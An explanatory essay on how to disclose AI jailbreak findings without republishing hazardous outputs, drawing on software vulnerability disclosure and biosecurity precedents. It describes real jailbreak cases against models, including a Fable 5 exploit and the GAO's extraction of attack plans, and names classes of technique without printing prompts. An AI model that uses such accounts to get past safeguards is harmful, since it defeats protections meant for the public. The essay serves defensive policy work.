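# Reporting AI jailbreaks without republishing the hazardous outputs

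## What a jailbreak finding contains and who can use it

Companies that build AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude add safeguards to try to stop people from using these systems to make weapons, break into computer networks or commit other serious crimes. For example, developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI system do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Academics, hobbyists, companies and government testers look for jailbreaks, mostly so that developers can fix the weaknesses, but criminals look for them too.

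Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide what to disclose and to whom. The developer needs enough detail to fix the flaw, and customers and lawmakers can reasonably expect to know that a product fails. But a full account may include a hazardous output, meaning an answer that could help someone cause serious harm, or a way to get more such answers. This conflict is easier to manage because a finding has several parts that can be shared separately, and different people have a use for each.

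### How safeguards fail

In *Explained*, a November 2026 newspaper primer, Kumari attributes much of the jailbreak problem to a conflict in training, which aims to make models follow instructions but also refuse some of them. Safety training cannot cover every way of phrasing a request. Models also answer the same prompt (the text a user gives them) differently each time, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats or alters it.

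Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that unusual prompts can bypass them. For Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. It also layered several kinds of safeguards. These measures led to refusals of ordinary work.

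In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a broader conclusion by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others that no AI system can be fully secured. News that somebody has jailbroken a model is therefore not very informative unless it includes how much the jailbreak unlocks.

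### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to give one specific kind of forbidden answer and little else. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on a whole class of forbidden requests, so someone who has it can keep asking new questions. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifiers but reaches only material they were blocking out of caution.

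There is less agreement on how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, requires the attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a rating system in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system gives its top mark for breadth to a jailbreak that works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. It has no percentage threshold. A technique could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

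How much a jailbreak matters depends on uplift as well as breadth. Uplift is the help a person gains beyond what other available tools and sources already give. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, then, the safeguard had failed but the jailbreak gave almost no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but comparing the model with others is the right kind of test.

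The baseline for uplift also changes over time. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have helped an attacker greatly by finding Log4Shell before anyone else could, but finding it today gives no uplift because every security scanner already detects it.

### The six parts of a finding

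Any account of a jailbreak draws on six kinds of information. The claim is that a particular system fails, and the success rate is how often it fails. The class of technique is a general label for the method, such as "role-play", without the wording that makes it work. The other three are the exact prompt, the model's output, and the test conditions. The test conditions are the model version, the safeguards switched on, the number of attempts, and who judged the answers.

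A covert test by the GAO shows that an institution can publish some of these parts and withhold others. Its investigators tried to get attack plans out of four popular chatbots. All four refused at first but produced a plan in under 12 hours once the investigators used jailbreaks. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the GAO's 18 November 2026 report included that claim, the result, the classes of technique and the names of the platforms. The GAO withheld the prompts and a key location in one of the plans. It also labelled the platforms A to D so that readers could not match a plan to the company whose model wrote it. This warned lawmakers of the problem but gave each company's customers less information about the product they use.

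The table shows what four kinds of reader can get from each part of a finding. How to weigh one column against another depends on the domain and on whether a fix exists.

| Part of the finding | The developer | Other researchers | The public | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that a system fails | A reason to investigate, but nothing to repair yet | A system worth testing | A warning about a product in use | Encouragement that the effort can succeed, and on which system |
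| Success rate | A measure of urgency, and a baseline for checking a fix | A way to compare models and track change | A sense of whether failure is rare or routine | An estimate of the cost, and a pointer to the weakest system |
| Class of technique | A place to look for related flaws | An idea to test on other models | A general grasp of why safeguards fail | A starting point that still takes work |
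| Exact prompt | The means to reproduce the failure and block it | Exact replication | Very little | A ready tool, for as long as it works |
| Output | Evidence of how serious the failure is | Material for a specialist to check | Proof, for the few who can judge it | The dangerous help itself, with no model needed |
| Test conditions | The version and the safeguard to repair | Grounds for trusting or doubting the result | Whether the result applies to the product they use | Some guidance on which version to try, and how persistently |

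Developers need the most detail. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard report form with fields for the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. The frequency is easy to leave out, but developers need it because a single transcript proves only that the system failed once.

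Success rates are misleading without the test conditions. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, objected in a WIRED report that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini. His point about severity is fair, because the count of 249 does not measure how severe the worst of those jailbreaks was.

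The leaderboard's zeros need just as careful a reading. Five days after it appeared, Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that testers had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that scored zero. This does not contradict the leaderboard, because FAR.AI had searched with a basic set of publicly documented techniques and had described the result as a floor. A reader who saw only the zero could mistake it for proof of security.

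The safety start-up Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A jailbreak success rate from single attempts therefore measures something different from a rate from sustained attacks.

A claim with no supporting detail is almost impossible to assess. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" it and obtained useful information on several sensitive topics. At the end of the month, Anthropic maintained that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor. To judge who is right, outsiders need the output, or at least the assessment of a qualified person who has seen it.

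### Why the prompt and the output are separate hazards

An attacker who has the exact prompt can use it to get answers to questions that the person who found it never thought of, and a universal jailbreak can produce a practically unlimited number of new outputs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, malicious users can harvest dangerous information from every affected model before the developers patch it.

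A jailbreak prompt can stop working, however. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure is the company's own and covers one technique on one model. Flaws often carry over to similar systems, as Longpre and Appel point out, so a prompt that no longer works on one system may still work on another. The problem is worst with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall or update every copy.

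People can use a hazardous output without the model, so improving a classifier doesn't protect against correct instructions that someone has already copied. Anthropic's draft scale accounts for this. Raters may raise the severity of a finding because of a single output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Outputs become less useful over time, but at very different speeds. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers as people install the fix, while instructions for a chemical reaction keep working because no vendor can patch the reaction.

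So redacting only the prompt or only the answer does not make a finding safe to publish. Readers can use the prompt to regenerate a redacted answer, and if only the prompt is redacted, they already have the hazardous answer.

### Information hazards and dual-use findings

The general problem is older than chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes closely fit the parts of a jailbreak finding.

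A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Hazardous outputs and exact prompts are data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out alone, such as the class of technique used in a jailbreak. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it, so even a claim that a system fails, given without details, carries some risk.

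Publishing a finding can also create an attention hazard. An adversary has many ways of doing harm and must search among them, so pointing to an especially potent one helps, even if the facts are already public. This weakens the common defence of reprinting dangerous material, that anyone could have found it online. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

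The word "true" in the definition matters for AI because models get things wrong and a novice often cannot tell. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as giving less uplift when only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to identify them. An expert who publicly confirms that a particular answer is correct supplies part of that expertise, so a report can make an output more hazardous just by confirming it.

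Bostrom catalogues these harms in his paper but deliberately leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Those benefits are large for jailbreaks because a jailbreak is normally a dual-use finding, meaning that it helps both people who defend against a harm and people who want to cause it. An attacker can use the prompt to extract answers, and a developer needs the same prompt to train a classifier against it.

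### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and non-disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing all details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. Jailbreakers do this when they post their working methods on X.

Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then telling the public once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes in traditional software security lasted a few months.

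Non-disclosure means that the finding never reaches the public, or does so only with the developer's consent. A contract often requires it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's reward programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from revealing the jailbreaks without permission, even after they have been resolved.

Safe harbour and controlled access affect who reports a jailbreak and who sees the sensitive parts. Testing for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use, so researchers ask for safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Controlled access means giving sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The developer can then receive everything, while a vetted specialist examines the output and the public reads the claim, the success rate and the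 test conditions. An embargo can therefore end on schedule without anyone publishing the prompt or the output.

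## How software security discloses flaws

Embargoes come from software security. Researchers and vendors (the companies or volunteer projects that make the software) have argued for about thirty years over who should learn of a flaw, and when. Proposals for reporting AI flaws, including Longpre and Appel's, borrow from the routine that resulted.

### From private report to public advisory

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO (2018) publishes with a sister body, defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions in a product that violate a security policy, whether or not anyone has written the policy down. A researcher who finds one normally writes to the vendor in private. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. One of the best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. A case that goes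 through CERT/CC runs like this:

1. **Private report.** The researcher sends CERT/CC a description of the flaw and asks for help.
2. **Confirmation.** CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff have no time.
3. **Embargo.** CERT/CC contacts the vendor and plans a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt to get in touch.
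4. **Fix.** The vendor develops and tests a patch. Where possible, it passes the patch privately to downstream vendors, which build the flawed component into their own products.
5. **Identifier.** The vendor or CERT/CC assigns a CVE ID, a number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
6. **Advisory.** CERT/CC shows a draft to the vendor and the researcher, usually one to two weeks before publication.
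7. **Publication.** On the agreed date the parties publish advisories that describe the flaw and tell users how to get the patch. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds an entry, normally with a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the model for later jailbreak ratings.

If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. The researcher is free to publish at any time, so the embargo depends on everyone's cooperation.

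Two ISO standards cover the vendor's side of this work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives outside reports and publishes advisories, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers internal work such as investigating a report and testing a patch. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of 29147 in 2024 but now lists it for revision. The comment period on a working draft that will replace the 2019 edition of 30111 closed on 25 February 2026.

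ISO/IEC 29147 requires a vendor's disclosure policy to include a way to contact the vendor, but a disclosure timeline is optional. The well-known deadlines come from the people who find flaws or coordinate their disclosure.

### Why researchers set deadlines

Vendors that want secrecy argue that publishing a flaw before there is a fix needlessly exposes users, so the vendor should decide when to publish. Supporters of full disclosure reply that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that a vendor under no pressure has little reason to hurry.

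Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, grew out of frustration with vendors' control over disclosure dates. Google Project Zero (2019) writes in its disclosure FAQ that its researchers let vendors set the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Such delays can do harm when attackers also know about a flaw, and the team has growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws its researchers report. It admits that it cannot tell in a particular case whether an attacker already knew.

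A deadline also gives researchers a reason not to publish immediately. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act. The compromise drew criticism when it was new. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that waiting 45 days for a vendor's fix "plays into the hands of the bad guys", though he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps. CERT/CC believes that large organisations already find 45 days difficult and that a shorter limit would not realistically help.

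The two policies stood as follows in 2026. The second column follows Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| Situation | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Vendor patches in time | Publication on the planned date | Details 30 days after the patch |
| No patch by the deadline | Publication anyway | Publication anyway |
| Vendor needs longer | Negotiable, for example when a fix means changing a technical standard | Up to 14 more days if a patch will be ready by then, with details on day 120 |
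| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably earlier publication | 7 days, with up to 3 days' grace; details 30 days after a patch that meets the 7-day deadline |

The extra 30 days in Project Zero's policy give users time to install the patch. The team sees little value in waiting much longer, because attackers study patches and quickly work out which flaws they fix. Most defenders lack the resources for that analysis, so withholding the details longer would mainly keep them from defenders.

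According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for reports to the authorities. These duties do not oblige anyone to publish technical details.

Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's deadlines. Between February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. The team has rarely made exceptions, but it kept Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors, private for 216 days.

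These are Project Zero's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Some of the speed may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

The backlog of reported flaws is also growing. According to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic's Glasswing programme has found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the volume of AI-found flaws is overwhelming maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out separate principles for flaws that its own tools find. A 90-day deadline is reasonable only if the vendor can handle reports about as fast as they arrive.

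### Evidence on patching speed and attacks

The main study of whether disclosure makes vendors patch faster is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006). Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site, and estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had good contacts with them or because its analysis was valuable.

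Nobody assigned these flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so the result is hard to interpret. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, re-analysed data from the same group of authors for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, flaws that only the vendor knew about got patches sooner than publicly disclosed ones. The post suggests this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

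The post then adjusts for severity and other factors, and concludes that private disclosure makes patches take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised version. The 35% figure looks like a misreading. The post uses a Cox model, which here estimates how quickly a patch arrives. A positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner, and the post's averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive. Its coefficients for severity and open source are also positive, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that patches for more severe flaws and for open source software came faster. If so, the first model is evidence against the pressure theory. But it fits the data very poorly, as the post says, so it is weak evidence in either direction. The 2006 estimate is still better, but it describes a software industry that hardly exists any more.

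A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has disclosed publicly, which makes such attacks hard to count. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found a way to count them afterwards. They had records of the files downloaded on 11 million computers, from customers who had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec. They looked for malicious files that exploited known flaws and checked which had been circulating before those flaws became public.

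Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, and nobody had previously noticed the early attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, The Register (2012) reported.

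Both sides can cite these numbers. Secrecy left some victims exposed for most of a year without knowing it, and publication then exposed far more people. But eighteen cases is a small sample, and the "up to" figure is the most extreme case, measured from a very low starting point. The method also misses flaws that never became public, so it cannot show how long the best-kept secrets last.

Project Zero maintains that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes no meaningful difference to attackers in the short term. The Symantec data does not necessarily contradict this, because the 18 flaws already had working attacks in circulation, while Project Zero typically publishes one part of an attack and an attacker must build the rest. Anyone skilled enough to do that could usually find another flaw. The team accepts that attackers do wait for flaws that need little extra work and for leaks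 of complete attacks.

A working jailbreak prompt is much more like a complete attack than like one link in a chain, because the reader only has to paste it in. Project Zero's reassurance is therefore a poor argument for publishing prompts.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

A middle course between silence and publication is to announce that a flaw exists without saying what it is. Project Zero began testing this on 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. It withholds technical details, demonstration code and anything else it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

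Willis (2025), writing for the team, says the aim is to help downstream vendors. A chip maker may fix its driver quickly, but phone customers remain exposed until phone makers build that fix into their own updates. With early public notice, phone makers know to ask the chip maker what is coming. Willis concedes that vendors with no downstream customers get unwelcome attention and nothing in return, but says such vendors account for a minority of the team's reports.

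On 3 November 2026, the tracker that Google Project Zero keeps for the trial listed 57 resolved reports from that year, with a median of 42 days from report to fix. Six other reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. The notices therefore let outsiders see who is late, including the team's own employer. Outsiders can learn much less about the delay that prompted the trial. For 46 of the 57 resolved reports, the tracker lists the date on which the first known user's device received the fix as "Unknown".

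The notices may also reveal more together than they do individually. Project Zero holds that knowing there is a flaw somewhere in a large component does not materially help an attacker, which seems right for a single notice. But 25 of the 44 reports still open on that date named the same target, Apple's image codecs, which encode and decode pictures. Anyone reading the list learns that these codecs are a productive place to search for flaws, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

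The best-known failure of a partial announcement happened in 2008, after the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a fake site even when they had typed the correct name. The flaw was in the protocol's design, so it affected many vendors. They prepared their fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and planned to explain it at a conference on 6 August, which would give network operators about a month to install the patches.

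The details stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a largely correct guess. A security company that already knew the details then posted an explanation confirming it. The company soon took the post down, but copies had spread. Working attack code was public within days, before many operators had installed the patch.

Experts had little to guess in this case because they knew which protocol was at fault, knew the flaw was severe, and could examine the patches. Someone with inside knowledge then confirmed the answer. By contrast, a Project Zero notice that lists only "Linux, Kernel" leaves millions of lines of code to search, and there is no patch yet to study.

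A jailbreak announcement could fall at either end of this range. "A universal jailbreak exists for this model" leaves many possible techniques to try. Naming the class of technique narrows the search, and unlike the DNS researchers, people hunting for a jailbreak can test each guess on the live product with almost no effort.

### How far a jailbreak resembles a software bug

The disclosure routine depends on a distinct bug, a patch that removes it, a vendor that can reproduce it, and a clear recipient for the report. These conditions usually hold for software, but all of them hold less well for jailbreaks, to different degrees.

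A bug usually sits in particular lines of code, and a program either has it or doesn't. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that machine-learning models have no such clear division, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. A universal jailbreak is also repeatable, so it is fairly close to a discrete bug. A single forbidden answer is more like the missed email, although the paper allows that some failures are unacceptable even once. Usable instructions for a weapon would surely be among them.

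The analogy with software is weakest for patches. A software vendor can usually find the faulty code and replace it, although patches are sometimes incomplete. An AI developer retrains the model or adjusts a classifier, which makes the jailbreak less likely to work without necessarily ruling it out. Anthropic's figure for the Amazon technique was a blocking rate of over 99%. A deadline for fixing a jailbreak therefore means little until somebody decides what blocking rate counts as fixed. Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem solved in one version of a model can return in the next, and they want developers to retest old reports periodically.

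An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once, so it does not need the 30 days that Project Zero allows for users to install a patch. Outsiders also cannot take apart a new classifier to learn what it blocks, as they can with a software patch. Developers of open-weight models have neither advantage.

Chatbot flaws are harder for an outsider to reproduce than for the developer. A good bug report names the software version, and anyone with that version can usually repeat the test. A chatbot's answers vary, and its users often cannot tell which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues note that the problem is no longer reproducible once the developer changes something. A researcher may then be unable to prove that the flaw existed, and the developer may be the only one who can check. Dated records and repeated trials help, but the developer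 still has the advantage.

Software flaws often involve more than one vendor, as the DNS case did. The affected vendors normally share a component or protocol, so a coordinator can identify whom to contact. A jailbreak can work on competing models that no published component connects, so the finder may not know which models are affected without testing each one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations receiving AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, which leaves the finder to notify each affected developer separately. Wider sharing would carry risk, however. Project Zero by default refuses to give its reports to third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches, while CERT/CC does share with trusted parties who can contribute to a fix.

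The software timetable can still work for a model. Cattell and colleagues cite the "divergence attack", in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published. Conditions were close to ideal, because the researchers had only one developer to notify and the effect was easy to recognise.

For harder cases, Cattell and colleagues would have researchers report "flaws" rather than "vulnerabilities". A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would have to publish that intent and scope in an extended model card, the document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. A report would consist of sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these violate the card. The developer would first check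 that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour violates the card. If it rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer would not show the researcher. An automated system would verify accepted reports and rerun them on later versions of the model.

The panel is the most useful part for jailbreaks because it addresses the problem of a developer judging claims that only it can check. The scope rule is riskier because it lets a developer exclude known problems that it does not intend to solve, or cannot solve, within a year. In one of the paper's examples, the card for a language model with no protections declares a whole class of attack out of scope, and a developer could exclude jailbreaks in the same way. The paper's "common use" clause partly remedies this by bringing widespread uses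 of a general-purpose model into scope even if the developer never listed them. The panel could also recommend publishing a serious problem that remained out of scope.

Automated retesting requires the system to keep the samples. For jailbreaks, that means a growing archive of working prompts and hazardous outputs, which would need controlled access and would be worth stealing. Keeping samples is less of a problem for the biased or mistaken outputs that are the paper's main concern.

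## How biology has handled dangerous results

Software researchers can publish the details of a flaw because a patch usually exists by then, but biologists rarely have one. If a paper shows how to make a virus spread more easily, the nearest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine or drug, which takes much longer to develop and must reach each person. A journal can't recall a method after publishing it, so once an experiment is over, withholding part of the result is one of the few ways left to limit its misuse.

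Biologists rarely withhold methods from their papers, because other laboratories need them to check and extend the work. US policy also favours openness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the government leaves fundamental research unrestricted unless the results are dangerous enough to classify. The best-known attempt at a compromise between open publication and classification began in 2011.

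### The bird flu papers

By 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 359 of the 600 people known to have caught it, according to Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012). The virus rarely passed from one person to another, but two US-funded groups had each altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

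The US government asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers. The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. For the first time, it recommended restrictions, advising the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data needed to repeat the experiments. The government would set up a secure system to give the full papers to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need.

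The request was not binding, but both groups reluctantly agreed and both journals delayed publication. Before deciding whether to redact, the editors wanted to know how legitimate researchers would get the missing details, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. No system for sharing those details existed. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one.

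When officials tried to build a system for restricting access, they ran into export-control law. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), an NPR report, explains that basic research is normally exempt from these controls, but only while the researchers share it freely. Both research groups lost the exemption when they agreed to limit access. When the board met again in March 2012, its foreign experts could read the revised papers only under special US and Dutch export licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies.

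Restricted access also threatened flu surveillance. Under a World Health Organization (WHO) agreement, countries supply samples of flu viruses and share in the benefits of research on them. Some of those countries might have seen secret results as a breach and become less willing to send samples. A WHO expert meeting in February 2012 recommended publishing both papers in full. According to a *Nature* editorial on the meeting, as summarised by the health policy organisation KFF, a system for giving the papers only to selected people "would be impossible to set up on any relevant timescale".

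In March the board reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarification. The majority judged that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's manuscript would enable misuse "immediately and directly". They also feared that attention to laboratory mutations would distract surveillance teams from the mutations that mattered in nature.

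The board attributed its reversal to the revised manuscripts and to new information, some of it secret, but did not say how much each mattered. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had ruled out sharing the papers with only some people. That left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and a board in that position may well release details it would rather restrict. The board again urged the government to build a system for controlled access.

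*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's paper even after US officials had accepted publication, but *Science* eventually published it too. *Nature*'s editors announced that, for the foreseeable future, they would not redact papers or give full versions only to selected readers, although they might still reject a paper as too dangerous. They argued that other scientists cannot review or build on a paper without its key methods. They also could not imagine a sensible test for who should see the full version, and did not believe that university laboratories would keep it confidential for long.

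The attempt at secrecy came late, too. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in September 2011, before the board's review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded both groups, learned how sensitive the results were only when the groups submitted their papers to journals. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute at this stage can be worse than openness or quiet restraint, because bad actors can learn from it which approaches experts fear most.

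### Botulinum toxin and horsepox

In 2013 researchers reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. Authors normally put a toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, but the researchers asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them publish without doing so. The journal agreed because existing antitoxins did not neutralise the toxin.

Withholding the sequence kept it from possible attackers, but also from most of the people who could have developed an antitoxin. Other laboratories later obtained strains of the bacterium and tested the toxin themselves. They found that it resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The discoverers had overestimated the danger, and their secrecy had made it harder for anyone to correct them. According to a commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote, scientists can also have selfish reasons for secrecy,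 and it is unethical to hold up competitors for personal or commercial gain.

The same problem arises with hazardous chatbot outputs. If only the tester and the developer have seen an answer, a mistake in assessing it may go unnoticed.

In January 2018, a journal published a paper showing how to make horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from scratch. Critics questioned the decision to publish it. Lewis and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that existing safeguards sometimes fail.

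### A flaw in DNA screening

A more successful attempt at restricted sharing began in late 2023. It had a major advantage over the bird flu case because somebody could patch the flaw.

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. While preparing a case study for a workshop, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software might not recognise. They made the problem public in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025).

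Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers followed software security practice and treated the flaw as a zero-day. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and other partners to test the screening tools and develop patches, and they published only after the patches were in wide use. The whole process took almost two years, whereas Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days. The toolmakers faced no outside deadline, but several of their employees co-authored the paper, so the people who had to fix the flaw were already taking part.

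The researchers found the flaw through computer studies. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, a guide for people in this position, recommends stopping there. It warns that making a dangerous agent to prove a point could be a crime, and that a practical demonstration may add to the information hazard. For the same reasons, someone who gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot should not test them.

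#### Access in tiers

Even after the patches, the methods and the examples of failure could still help an attacker, so it remained unclear how much to publish. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to hold more back.

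The compromise was to publish the paper but leave the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data above them, and the most critical software at the top. Microsoft does not explain this order, but software, like a jailbreak prompt, can generate new hazardous material.

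A researcher who wants access gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the programme does not depend on annual funding.

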